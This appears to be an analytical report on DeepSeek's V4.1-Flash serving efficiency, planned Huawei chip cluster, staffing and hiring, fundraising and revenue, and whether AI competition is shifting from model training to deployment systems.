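V4.1-Flash's cache is about a quarter of the size of V4-Flash's. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V4, V4-Flash's cache for a million tokens is 7 per cent of the size of V3.2's. On these figures, V4.1-Flash needs less than 2 per cent of the cache space that V3.2 did.

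DeepSeek also reduced the amount of data it stores between requests. For V4, it saved the local cache to SSDs at the end of each prompt and each answer, which took up nearly half the space. The local cache covers only 128 tokens, but every layer has its own. If its entries also hold 512 numbers, at one byte each, the 40 layers of V4.1-Flash would need about 2.6 megabytes, as much as the global cache for nearly 3,000 tokens. A conversation with many short turns would produce many of these copies, which are rarely reused after a few minutes.

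V4.1-Flash keeps the local cache in ordinary memory for a few minutes and then discards it. If the user comes back later, the model recomputes it approximately from the last 128 tokens. Keeping the local cache off the SSDs halves the stored data, and the smaller global cache cuts the remainder to a quarter, so V4.1-Flash stores about one eighth as much as V4-Flash. The global cache stays available for at least 72 hours, so the shop owner could leave a repair on Monday afternoon and resume it on Thursday morning without the model rereading the history.

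### How many conversations fit?

At 890 bytes per token, the global cache for a million-token conversation takes up 0.89 gigabytes. The same conversation on V4-Flash needs about 3.6 gigabytes. With 100 gigabytes of GPU memory set aside for caches, the numbers that fit are:

V4.1-Flash: 100 ÷ 0.89 ≈ 112 conversations

V4-Flash: 100 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 28 conversations

Few conversations are anywhere near that long. At 50,000 tokens each, more than 2,200 would fit with V4.1-Flash.

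This calculation leaves out other things that need memory, the largest of which is the model itself. Even at half a byte per weight, its 552 billion weights occupy 276 gigabytes, so DeepSeek has to spread them over several chips before it can store any conversations. The local caches and the temporary results of each calculation take up more. The chips also may not be able to answer all 112 conversations quickly, even if they fit in memory. The fourfold gain applies only to memory, so the cost per answer will fall by less if something else is the limit.

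### What the service engineers can save

The design of V4.1-Flash lowers the cost of serving it for everyone who runs it, including competitors who download it. The rest of the saving depends on the engineers who run each company's own service. The engineers DeepSeek advertised for in September could work on this part without waiting for a new model.

Batching, or processing many conversations together, is probably the most important technique. To produce a token, a GPU has to fetch the weights it needs from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation. Batching lets it use the weights several times for each fetch. The experts make this harder because each token uses only six of the 384. A batch of 64 tokens therefore gives each expert one token on average, and it takes a batch of 2,048 to give each expert 32. Large services can fill such batches more easily than small ones, and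 a smaller cache helps because more conversations fit in memory at once. But users have to wait while a batch fills, so engineers must balance cost against speed.

Routing decides which machine handles a request, and a poor choice can waste the cache. Take the fiftieth step of the billing repair, which has 69,000 tokens of input, 1,000 of them new. If the cache is available, the model reads 1,000 tokens. If the request goes to a machine that can't get the cache in time, it reads all 69,000. When this happens to just one request in a hundred, the average rises to:

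0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 69,000 = 1,680 tokens

A miss rate of one per cent thus adds 68 per cent to the reading. DeepSeek has so much agent traffic that small improvements in routing and storage could be worth a lot.

DeepSeek reserves 10 per cent of each machine's ordinary memory for local caches and relies on their short lifetime to make room for new ones. Engineers must reserve enough memory to limit how much the model recomputes, while leaving enough for other software on the machine.

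DeepSeek also runs prefill and decoding on separate groups of machines, with a third group for images, so engineers can add machines to whichever group is short of capacity. For instance, when thousands of agents start work and send long files, prefill needs more machines first. The drawback is that the cache has to be transferred from one group to another.

Recovery from breakdowns affects cost as well as reliability. If a machine fails during a long session, another can continue from the stored cache, but the software has to find the cache and avoid charging the customer twice. If the caches are lost too, the remaining machines will have to reread all the interrupted sessions at once, which could overload them. DeepSeek has not said whether anything like this prolonged its outages.

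Model design and service engineering overlap. Discarding the local cache, for example, is a storage decision, but it works only because the model still performs acceptably with an approximate replacement. This may be why DeepSeek wanted its API engineers to develop the service together with its inference software.

### The planned Huawei cluster

Better software can make each chip serve more users, but DeepSeek also wants many more chips. In early September, Bloomberg reported that the company planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), DeepSeek intends to use them for inference and has no current plans to train models on them. The chips would provide only part of the site's eventual capacity.

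The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* places the site in Ulanqab, with a planned power supply of about one gigawatt, and gives late 2027 or early 2028 as the likely start of partial operation. The planned cluster therefore can't relieve the shortage behind V4-Pro's limits any time soon. The reports rely on unnamed sources, and the company had not confirmed them. DeepSeek's August advertisements for data-centre staff in Ulanqab are evidence that the site exists, but not of the number or make of the chips.

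Huawei may also struggle to supply the chips. *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), which gives a fuller version of Bloomberg's account, reports that a shortage of parts such as high-end memory would limit production of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands this year. Huawei also has other customers, so DeepSeek's order could take more than a year to fill. DeepSeek would buy more of Huawei's best chips if they were available.

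DeepSeek's own models have probably added to the competition for Huawei's chips. According to Digital Today, The Information reported before V4's release that the model would run on Huawei's newest chips, and that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were ordering large numbers of them to offer V4 to their own customers. That report concerned a different chip in the same family, the 950PR.

Each 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory, and Huawei can connect up to 8,192 of the chips into what it calls a supernode. DeepSeek's order would fill nearly 20 supernodes of that size. CBINEWS reports that the two companies will design supernodes together to handle long texts faster and more cheaply.

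### Moving the software to Huawei chips

A trained model can in principle run on any chip, but DeepSeek gets much of its speed from small routines written to suit the memory and circuits of a particular GPU. It merges many operations into each routine to avoid moving data back and forth, so most layers of V4.1-Flash need only 15 routines during prefill and 11 during decoding. To run as efficiently on Huawei chips, the model would need a Huawei version of each routine. Engineers would have to tune each version and then check that its results match the original's.

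DeepSeek has made some choices that should help. It writes routines in TileLang, a programming language that leaves more low-level detail to software, so moving a routine to another chip may take less rewriting by hand. DeepSeek also chose a standard four-bit format for the data the model uses to search its cache. Chips from many makers can handle this format, though others were more accurate in DeepSeek's tests. The rest of the global cache uses a more accurate format, but the chip doesn't need special circuits for it because software converts the data back before calculating.

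The connections between chips need work too. The experts are spread over many chips, and every token has to reach the right six experts in every layer. A method of sending tokens that is fast on Nvidia's network may be slow on Huawei's. The API engineers would then have to run both kinds of machine, send each request to a suitable one and make sure customers get the same quality from either.

Training would be harder to move to Huawei chips than inference. A training run ties thousands of chips together for weeks, and one fault can stop them all. If a machine fails during inference, the service can send the user's request to another. DeepSeek tried to train earlier models on Huawei chips but still relies on Nvidia's for training, according to Сизов.

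### How US chip rules affect DeepSeek

The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies since 2022. This scarcity gives DeepSeek a strong reason to use its Nvidia chips where they are hardest to replace. If Huawei's chips can handle users' requests, DeepSeek can keep more of its Nvidia chips for training. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called the shift to Huawei a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web. He has an obvious commercial interest, but the planned order would give Huawei a large customer and considerable practical experience.

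Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). How much computing power DeepSeek loses depends on how much it rents abroad and whether its suppliers get licences. The rule would not cover the Ulanqab cluster, because the site is in China and the chips are Huawei's.

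The rule will probably affect training more than inference. Huawei chips can already do some of the inference, and foreign customers can run V4.1-Flash on their own Nvidia chips. That seems to fall outside the rule because the computing power doesn't go to a Chinese company, but the company running the model would keep the revenue.

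## How large is the expansion, and can DeepSeek pay for it and fill the posts?

DeepSeek can afford 150 engineers many times over, but it is less clear whether it can find them quickly. How much they would enlarge the company is hard to estimate because DeepSeek doesn't publish its headcount.

### How many people work at DeepSeek?

The last figure from a named person dates from early 2025, when Liang said the company had 160 people. Yicai pointed out in September 2026 that DeepSeek had disclosed nothing more recent. The later figures come from unnamed sources and outside estimates, and they disagree:

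- **26 June 2026: no more than 200.** A person close to DeepSeek gave this figure to the Chinese outlet Ifeng Tech for *DeepSeek成立以来规模最大扩招，意味着什么？* (2026) and added that more than half of the staff worked on algorithms.
- **8 September: 300 to 500.** 梦晨 gives this range without a source, and 龙 attributes it to outside estimates.
- **9 September: about 300.** 金融界's *新股消息* (2026) relays this figure from an account on the messaging service WeChat.

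If DeepSeek had at most 200 people in late June, reaching 300 by early September would mean growing by at least half in about eleven weeks, which is fast but possible for a company trying to double. Reaching 500 would mean hiring at least 300 people over the same summer, so the lower end of the September range is more believable. The June and September figures may also cover different groups. DeepSeek takes interns in many jobs, for instance, and an estimate that includes them would be higher.

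DeepSeek's Chinese rivals differ widely in size. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, had 883 employees according to its 2025 prospectus, and Moonshot has only about 300, as 白鲸实验室's *DeepSeek今年将扩招到1000人* (2026) reported. Moonshot did not add staff even after its Kimi K3 model became a hit. A developer can evidently stay competitive with a few hundred people, at least for a while.

### How much would 150 engineers add?

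The answer depends heavily on the starting figure. This table assumes that DeepSeek fills every post and nobody leaves:

| Staff before hiring | 150 posts as a share of staff | Staff after hiring | Staff after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 75% | 350 | 400 |
| 300 | 50% | 450 | 600 |
| 500 | 30% | 650 | 1,000 |

On the September estimates, the plan would enlarge DeepSeek by 30 to 50 per cent. Whether that would complete the doubling it promised ten weeks earlier, in June, depends on its size at the time, and it may have been smaller then. If it had 200 people in June and 300 in September, it was already halfway there, and 150 more would take it past the target of 400. If it had 300 at both dates, the same 150 would take it only halfway.

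People also leave, so if 150 engineers join while 40 other employees resign, the company grows by 110. To measure progress towards the pledge, an outsider would need to know the June headcount and how many people have joined and left since.

The pledge was also to double every department, which the company's total headcount can't show. If Ifeng Tech's source was right, fewer than 100 people, including administrators, worked on anything other than algorithms in June. The 150 posts would more than double that group without adding any researchers, so DeepSeek's engineering side would grow much more than the company-wide percentages suggest.

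An investor at a leading firm told 白鲸实验室 that DeepSeek's target for 2026 was 1,000 staff. To get there from 300 in early September, DeepSeek would have to add about 43 people a week, net of departures, until the end of December. Even from 500, it would need about 31 a week. This looks out of reach for 2026, though 1,000 could well be a longer-term aim.

Growth on this scale would also strain the way DeepSeek works. Ifeng Tech's source described a very flat organisation in which more than a hundred people could share one technical document and see what everyone else was doing. The number of possible pairs of colleagues rises from 19,900 among 200 people to about 101,000 among 450. Nobody can keep track of that many colleagues' work, so the company will probably need more managers and more formal ways of dividing tasks. 白鲸实验室 expects the expansion to test Liang's management as much as his technical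 judgement.

### Has DeepSeek filled the posts?

There is no public evidence on whether DeepSeek has filled the posts. The most direct account is Ifeng Tech's report of 27 October, in which several unnamed people described the recent expansion as very rapid. One of them, a person close to DeepSeek, said the company was presenting investors with a new growth plan that included a much larger team. The report gives no number of hires. DeepSeek was raising money at the time, which gave people around the deal a reason to emphasise growth.

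Yan Wentao, formerly a partner at the venture capital arm of the investment firm Hillhouse, became DeepSeek's chief financial officer in late September, according to 刘. His appointment fills an important gap as the company prepares to sell shares to the public, but it doesn't show whether DeepSeek can hire the back-end engineers it wants.

Counting advertisements doesn't help much either, because one listing can cover dozens of places, as Cui's two job titles did in September. 李 found 47 openings on DeepSeek's recruitment site on 22 June, but a later fall in that number could mean that DeepSeek had filled, merged or abandoned them. The company was still advertising at the end of November, but for different work.

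The products DeepSeek released in September and October don't show that the new engineers had arrived, either. A candidate who saw Cui's post on 7 September had to pass the interviews and then, usually, serve a notice period. Few could have started before October, and the desktop version of DeepSeek Harness came out on 29 September.

DeepSeek's planned stock market listing may provide a better count of its employees, since a prospectus would probably state the number, as Zhipu's did. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* reported in July that DeepSeek hoped to finish its financial statements by the end of December, apply in late 2026 or early 2027, and list in China during 2027. The preparations were at an early stage in September. The investment bank CITIC Securities had begun examining the company but had not signed the formal agreement to prepare it for listing, according to 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议*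 (2026).

### What makes recruitment hard?

One obstacle is the time hiring takes. If DeepSeek interviewed ten candidates for each post and gave each candidate four one-hour interviews, filling 150 posts would take 6,000 hours of interviewing. If 100 employees shared the load, each would lose 60 hours, or about a week and a half of work, and many of them would be engineers who keep the overloaded systems running. Cui was already interviewing every day in June, when he was trying to fill only three kinds of job.

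Experience with agents is also scarce. Bai Shuo, an executive of the China Computer Federation's digital finance branch, told National Business Daily that the technology was changing too fast for the supply of harness specialists to keep up (*DeepSeek发布招聘信息，计划所有部门规模扩大至少一倍，加码Harness人才布局*, 2026). The shortage is a bigger problem for Cui's own team than for most of the September posts. Chinese internet companies have long employed many back-end engineers, and DeepSeek asks applicants to *use* agents expertly, which a good engineer can learn in months. The hardest posts to fill are probably those for low-level work on DSec, which need specialists in operating systems.

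Those people have other choices. ByteDance and Xiaomi have recently hired away some of DeepSeek's researchers, according to 金融界, which doesn't name them or say how many left. The departures show that rivals are willing to outbid DeepSeek or can offer something it lacks, though not that it will struggle to recruit engineers. Each departure also leaves another post to fill.

李 cites a report by The Information that Liang used the June funding round to bar investors from poaching DeepSeek's staff or backing employees who leave to start their own companies. If the report is correct, the ban covers some important potential employers, since Tencent, NetEase and JD.com all invested in that round. It would also stop several venture capital firms from funding any employee who leaves to found a rival.

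But ByteDance and Xiaomi are not on the published lists of investors in either round, so the clause would not bind the two companies that reportedly took researchers from DeepSeek. The clause also helps DeepSeek only with keeping staff, since Tencent's promise not to hire from DeepSeek does not make it easier for DeepSeek to recruit an engineer from ByteDance.

The pool is smaller still because employees must be able to work in Chinese. After rumours that DeepSeek refused to hire foreigners, Cui wrote in June that there was no such rule, and he compared the language requirement to American companies' expectation that staff can work in English. The requirement is reasonable for a company whose documents and meetings are in Chinese, but it rules out most engineers abroad, including many with experience running very large AI services.

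DeepSeek can probably fill most of the server-side posts, because it is famous, well funded and open to new graduates as well as experienced engineers. It may take longer to find specialists in operating systems and virtual machines.

### How much money has DeepSeek raised?

In June, DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan, which many reports round to 50 billion. 金融界 breaks the sum down by investor:

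| Investor | Billion yuan (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker, and related funds | 5 |
| NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital | 3 each |
| Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang | 1.5 each |
| National AI fund | 0.98 |

These amounts add up to 50.98 billion yuan, which matches the reported total. Liang supplied nearly two-fifths of the money, so DeepSeek raised about 31 billion yuan from others. Estimates of the company's value after the round vary more widely. 刘 put it at about 400 billion yuan in June but cited about 330 billion in November.

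The second round began in July with a target of 50 billion yuan, at a valuation of about 500 billion before the new money. Strong demand led DeepSeek to raise the target twice. 郑 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* that the final amount was about 105.5 billion yuan, which valued the company at 615.5 billion including the new money. The two rounds together would total about 156.5 billion yuan.

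DeepSeek has not disclosed the amount, and neither does the official filing, as Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* pointed out. The company registry does confirm that a new shareholder, a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan, now owns 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek. Thirty-one investors have joined this partnership. The press figures imply almost the same stake:

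105.5 ÷ 615.5 ≈ 17.1 per cent

This supports the ratio between the two figures but not the figures themselves, since 50 billion yuan invested in a company worth 290 billion would give the same stake. The investors' individual shares offer a second check. Tencent holds 9.5653 per cent of the partnership and reportedly paid about 10 billion yuan. A fund run by Monolith holds 7.174 per cent and put in about 7.5 billion, according to STAR Market Daily's *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (2026). The total should therefore be:

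From Tencent's share: 10 ÷ 0.095653 ≈ 104.5 billion yuan

From Monolith's share: 7.5 ÷ 0.07174 ≈ 104.5 billion yuan

Both results are within 1 per cent of the reported 105.5 billion, which makes the total credible, although the two amounts are press figures and could share a source. The match doesn't show that all the money has arrived. The partners' registered contributions come to only about 3.4 billion yuan, and registration doesn't show that they have been paid.

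Investors have little say over how DeepSeek spends the money. They put it into partnerships that Liang controls and have no voting rights, so he can expand the staff without their approval. However, Zheng notes that the national AI fund invested by a different route in June. STAR Market Daily's sources said that in the second round DeepSeek vetted would-be investors, gave them little information and rejected nearly all requests for better terms.

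Hiring is one declared use of the funds, but not the main one. *大扩军之后，DeepSeek怎么走* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, summarises press reports that the June money was partly for computing power and better staff benefits. 金融界 lists the purposes of the second round as computing infrastructure, model development, and hiring and keeping staff.

### What does DeepSeek earn?

The only public figure for DeepSeek's revenue is weak evidence that it can pay for the expansion. In early September, 刘 relayed a report that DeepSeek had reached $500 million in annual recurring revenue, and the company did not respond to it. Companies usually calculate annual recurring revenue by projecting their recent regular income over a full year. For a business that charges by use, the projection can quickly become wrong because customers can send fewer requests the next month without cancelling anything.

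500 million dollars is about 3.4 billion yuan at recent exchange rates. The second round valued DeepSeek at more than 180 times that amount, so the investors must be counting on enormous growth. Some of that growth may come from the investors. A person familiar with the deal told STAR Market Daily that several internet platforms that invested in the round would later work with DeepSeek.

DeepSeek also raised its API prices in August by up to elevenfold, 刘 reported. That is the largest increase, so a customer's bill may have risen much less. Fortune reported a rise of more than fourfold for peak hours.

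A fourfold price rise reduces revenue only if use drops by more than 75 per cent, and an elevenfold rise only if use drops by more than about 91 per cent. The rapid growth in API traffic through early November suggests that overall use did not fall nearly that much, although some of that traffic came from free credit for desktop users.

The August increases may no longer be a good guide to what customers pay. On 8 September, two days before releasing V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek promised that the model would be cheaper to use, according to 白鲸实验室. The revenue report appeared at about the same time, too early to show how several months of the new prices and the new model would affect DeepSeek's income.

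### What would 150 engineers cost?

Pay will vary a great deal with experience. Suppose each engineer costs DeepSeek between 500,000 and 2 million yuan a year, including salary, bonus, social insurance and equipment but not company shares. These are assumptions, not DeepSeek's pay scales. The yearly bill would be:

Low: 150 × 500,000 = 75 million yuan

High: 150 × 2,000,000 = 300 million yuan

That is between 0.15 and 0.6 per cent of the June funding. The conclusion hardly depends on the assumed salaries, because each of the 150 engineers would have to cost 3.4 million yuan a year to use up even 1 per cent of that funding.

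DeepSeek has spent similar sums on investments much less central to its business. Through a fund, it put about 175 million yuan into the share offering of the memory-chip maker CXMT and 141 million into that of the robot maker Unitree, according to 金融界. Together, the investments exceed the high estimate of what the 150 engineers would cost for a year.

DeepSeek could afford even a far larger workforce. A thousand employees at 2 million yuan each would cost 2 billion yuan a year, and the June round alone could cover that for 25 years. Paying them from income would be harder, since 2 billion yuan is about 60 per cent of reported annual revenue and DeepSeek also has to pay for its machines.

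Computing costs much more than the new engineers would. Spread across the 160,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek reportedly wants for Ulanqab, the high estimate of 300 million yuan comes to 1,875 yuan per chip, far less than such a chip costs. If a few of the new engineers made the service even slightly more efficient, the savings on hardware could cover the wages of all 150.

DeepSeek could also offer shares to compete with ByteDance and other rich employers. Giving each of the 150 engineers shares worth 5 million yuan would total 750 million yuan, or about 0.12 per cent of the company at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. A listing in 2027 would make the shares more attractive, because employees could eventually sell them on the open market.

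## Is competition in AI shifting from models to systems and applications?

Global Times drew a conclusion about the whole industry from DeepSeek's notice. The Chinese state runs the newspaper and has an interest in the idea that Chinese models have caught up with American ones, so the claim needs support from elsewhere. The argument comes from two outside commentators whom Tao interviewed: Chen Jing, a vice-president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, and Wang Peng, a research fellow at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences. Put in order, it has four steps:

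1. Leading models are becoming alike. Chen says that Chinese and US models now perform similarly on most tasks.
2. Customers therefore no longer ask whether a model can do a job. They ask how quickly, reliably and cheaply it does it.
3. Companies therefore gain more from better systems for running models than from better training.
4. DeepSeek's hiring is a sign of this change. Wang adds that leading Chinese AI companies in general are hiring more for engineering and deployment.

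Most of the argument depends on models being similar in quality. If some are much better than others, a fast, cheap service built on a weaker model will not satisfy customers with difficult work.

### Are the leading models converging?

On the day Tao's article appeared, 刘 reported a ranking that fits poorly with the first step. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, had given DeepSeek 36 points on its Intelligence Index, which put it 15th. Claude and GPT-6 models held the top two places, and Zhipu was 7th, Kimi 9th and Qwen 13th. 刘 added that DeepSeek had slipped in the rankings during 2026.

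The ranking soon went out of date, because DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash two days later. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, the company compared the new model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

| Test | V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 90.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 (software engineering) | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
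| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 54.8 | 50.3 | 45.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (expert command-line work) | 31.2 | 51.8 | 39.9 |
| ProgramBench (programs that pass nearly all hidden tests) | 20.3 | 37.0 | 23.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 36.8 | 56.3 | 44.5 |

V4.1-Flash leads on the first three tests and trails by up to 20.6 points on the other three. Its lead on DeepSWE is only 0.2 points, while its score on that test varied by 8.7 points depending on which harness DeepSeek used.

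Models look more alike on easy tests than on hard ones. Suppose a test has 90 routine tasks and 10 difficult ones. Two models complete all the routine tasks, but one completes one difficult task and the other completes six, so they score 91 and 96. The scores are five points apart, but the second model completed six times as many difficult tasks.

DeepSeek acknowledges that the narrow margins do not mean V4.1-Flash matches, on the most difficult work, the leading closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It says Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra are still ahead on such work, but neither is in its table of results.

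Independent tests support that admission. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index on 27 October so that 60 per cent of the score came from tests with private questions or withheld answers. The results included:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 |
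| V4.1-Flash (October version) | DeepSeek | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 32 |

The best open-weights model was 3 points behind the leader in the previous version of the index and 12 points behind in the new one. Private questions, which developers cannot train on, may have widened the gap, and the new tests are also harder. Artificial Analysis made both changes at once, so the size of each effect is unknown, but either way the earlier 3-point gap was a poor guide to how the models compare on difficult work.

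DeepSeek's score fell from 36 points in September to 32 in October, but this does not mean that its models had become worse. Artificial Analysis had warned that the index was changing quickly. It made an interim update on 4 September and planned more. The October ranking compares open with closed models, not China with the United States, so a closed Chinese model could score higher than Kimi. V4.1-Flash belongs to DeepSeek's smaller and cheaper line.

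The leaders have since moved further ahead. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* gives the model, released in November, a score of 65. If the index stayed the same in between, that is 33 points above DeepSeek's October model.

The gap is much smaller in some kinds of work. FrontierCode 2.0, one of the tests in the index, has 132 tasks from real software projects, and a solution passes only if the project's maintainers would accept it. V4.1-Flash passed 28 per cent, against 46 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. But 杨 (2026) pointed out in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that it beat Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 25.7 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, at 25.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67 per cent. On scientific research tasks, however, GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent, Kimi 34 and DeepSeek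 13.

Chen's best evidence would be what ordinary users think. On the website Arena, people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives the ratings for 16 to 22 November: 1,527 for the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 1,488 for Kimi K3, the highest-rated Chinese model, in 22nd place. The ratings work like those in chess, so the 39-point difference implies how often voters would prefer the leader, leaving ties aside:

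1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters would choose Gemini about 56 times in 100, which is not a decisive advantage. Many models can answer most people's questions, and the votes show which answers people prefer, which may not be the correct ones.

A developer can also stay the same number of months behind the leaders while the gap in performance grows. In its April technical report on V4, DeepSeek estimated from reasoning tests that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the leading models. Suppose the leaders gain one point a month on some index and a rival is five months behind, so the gap is five points. If the leaders speed up to three points a month and the rival stays five months behind, the gap grows to 15 points.

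Chen's first step is therefore about right for everyday tasks and wrong for difficult ones, where the best US models are clearly ahead.

### How do customers choose between models?

Chen is right that when two models can both do a job, customers choose between them on price and speed. The owner of the online shop has no reason to pay for the best model if a cheaper one can repair the billing program. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 3 points below Claude Opus 5.5 and cost $1.27 per task, compared with $10.04 for Opus, which saves $8,770 over a thousand tasks.

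Chen also says that a provider's efficiency determines its profit margin. For example, if a service brings in 100 yuan and costs 80 to run, cutting that cost by a tenth raises the profit from 20 yuan to 28. But he exaggerates when he says that inference costs climb "exponentially" with the number of users. Twice as many users with similar habits would need about twice as much computing, or less if the servers can process more requests together.

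On difficult tasks, ability is part of the cost. Let *c* be the price of an attempt, *h* the cost of having someone check it and *p* the chance that it succeeds. If the customer keeps trying until an attempt succeeds, and the attempts are independent, the expected cost is:

(*c* + *h*) ÷ *p*

Take success rates of 46 and 28 per cent, as on FrontierCode, and suppose that the better model costs $10 an attempt, the weaker one $1 and an engineer's check $30. These prices are invented. The costs per success are:

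Better model: (10 + 30) ÷ 0.46 ≈ $87

Weaker model: (1 + 30) ÷ 0.28 ≈ $111

The better model is cheaper overall, although each attempt costs ten times as much. Without the cost of checks, the weaker one would be much cheaper, at about $4 against $22. In practice, a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again, which puts the weaker one at a further disadvantage. Customers who choose only by cost may therefore want the best model if checking for failures is expensive.

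Prices suggest that some customers do. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, four times the median in Artificial Analysis's comparison, even though the model takes 44 minutes on an average test task. A list price doesn't show how many people pay it, but Chen himself says Chinese API prices are a fraction of what premium foreign services charge. He treats the gap as room for growth, but one would also expect it if customers thought the best foreign models were better. Lower incomes in China could explain part of the difference.

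### Does training matter less than it did?

Chen says that competition is moving from training models to building systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published evidence on 22 November that training still matters a great deal. His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training.

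Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text, the tester takes the natural logarithm of each probability, averages them and changes the sign:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

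If the model gives every correct token a probability of 50 per cent, the loss is 0.69. At 60 per cent, the loss is 0.51, so a lower loss means better predictions.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on code from its own projects that it had kept out of the training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the results for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability assigned to the correct token had therefore been rising by about 2 per cent a year and was now rising by about 17 per cent a year.

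The change is so abrupt that several people have questioned what it means. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a concern from the philosopher Toby Ord that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits using little test data. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the recent pace may not last. But OpenAI would still have caught up by training better models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition has moved away from models.

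Evidence from the years before 2026 seems to support Chen more. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's models still improved enormously, mainly through reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capabilities. Pretraining mattered less in that period than it had before, but training as a whole did not, because reinforcement learning is also training.

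A fall in loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the equivalent record for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, and warned that loss leaves out everything that reinforcement learning adds. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indexes do not show OpenAI's sudden acceleration. To explain this gap, METR's researchers hypothesize that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The OpenAI record is good evidence that the company's pretraining has improved quickly, but weaker evidence that its models have become more useful at the same rate.

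DeepSeek is also putting more into pretraining. It trained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion. The computing needed for pretraining is roughly proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the number of weights the model uses for each one. V4-Flash uses 13 billion and V4.1-Flash 16 billion when it predicts text, so the increase is about:

(45 × 16) ÷ (32 × 13) ≈ 1.7 times

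DeepSeek plans to keep developing its models. It calls V4.1-Flash a new starting point for scaling up the model's design, its pretraining and the later stages of training together, which suggests the company still thinks model quality helps decide who wins.

Work on data also blurs Chen's distinction between models and systems, because collecting, filtering and storing data is largely engineering. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of methods and datasets published from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed to reach the same ability by a factor of 12, while better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The study covers only small models and fairly easy tests, so the ratio may differ for large models.

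### What does the hiring show about the industry?

Wang gives no figures for his claim that Chinese AI companies are hiring more engineers, and Tao describes hiring only at DeepSeek. DeepSeek could be hiring for reasons of its own, such as to strengthen the engineering, operations and customer services that Wang says were previously thin.

If DeepSeek had 200 employees in June, half working on algorithms, and then hired 150 engineers and nobody else, the share working on algorithms would drop from 50 to 29 per cent. A developer that already had plenty of engineers would show no such change, even if it faced the same competition. DeepSeek may simply be acquiring the staff that larger companies already have.

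A proper test would compare several developers, such as Zhipu, Moonshot and Alibaba in China and OpenAI or Anthropic in the United States. It would count research and engineering staff separately, using the same dates and rules for each company, and check whether the proportion of engineers had risen at most of them. Job advertisements are a poor substitute for staff numbers. Job titles can also mislead, because an engineer who builds training environments might count as research staff at one company and infrastructure staff at another.

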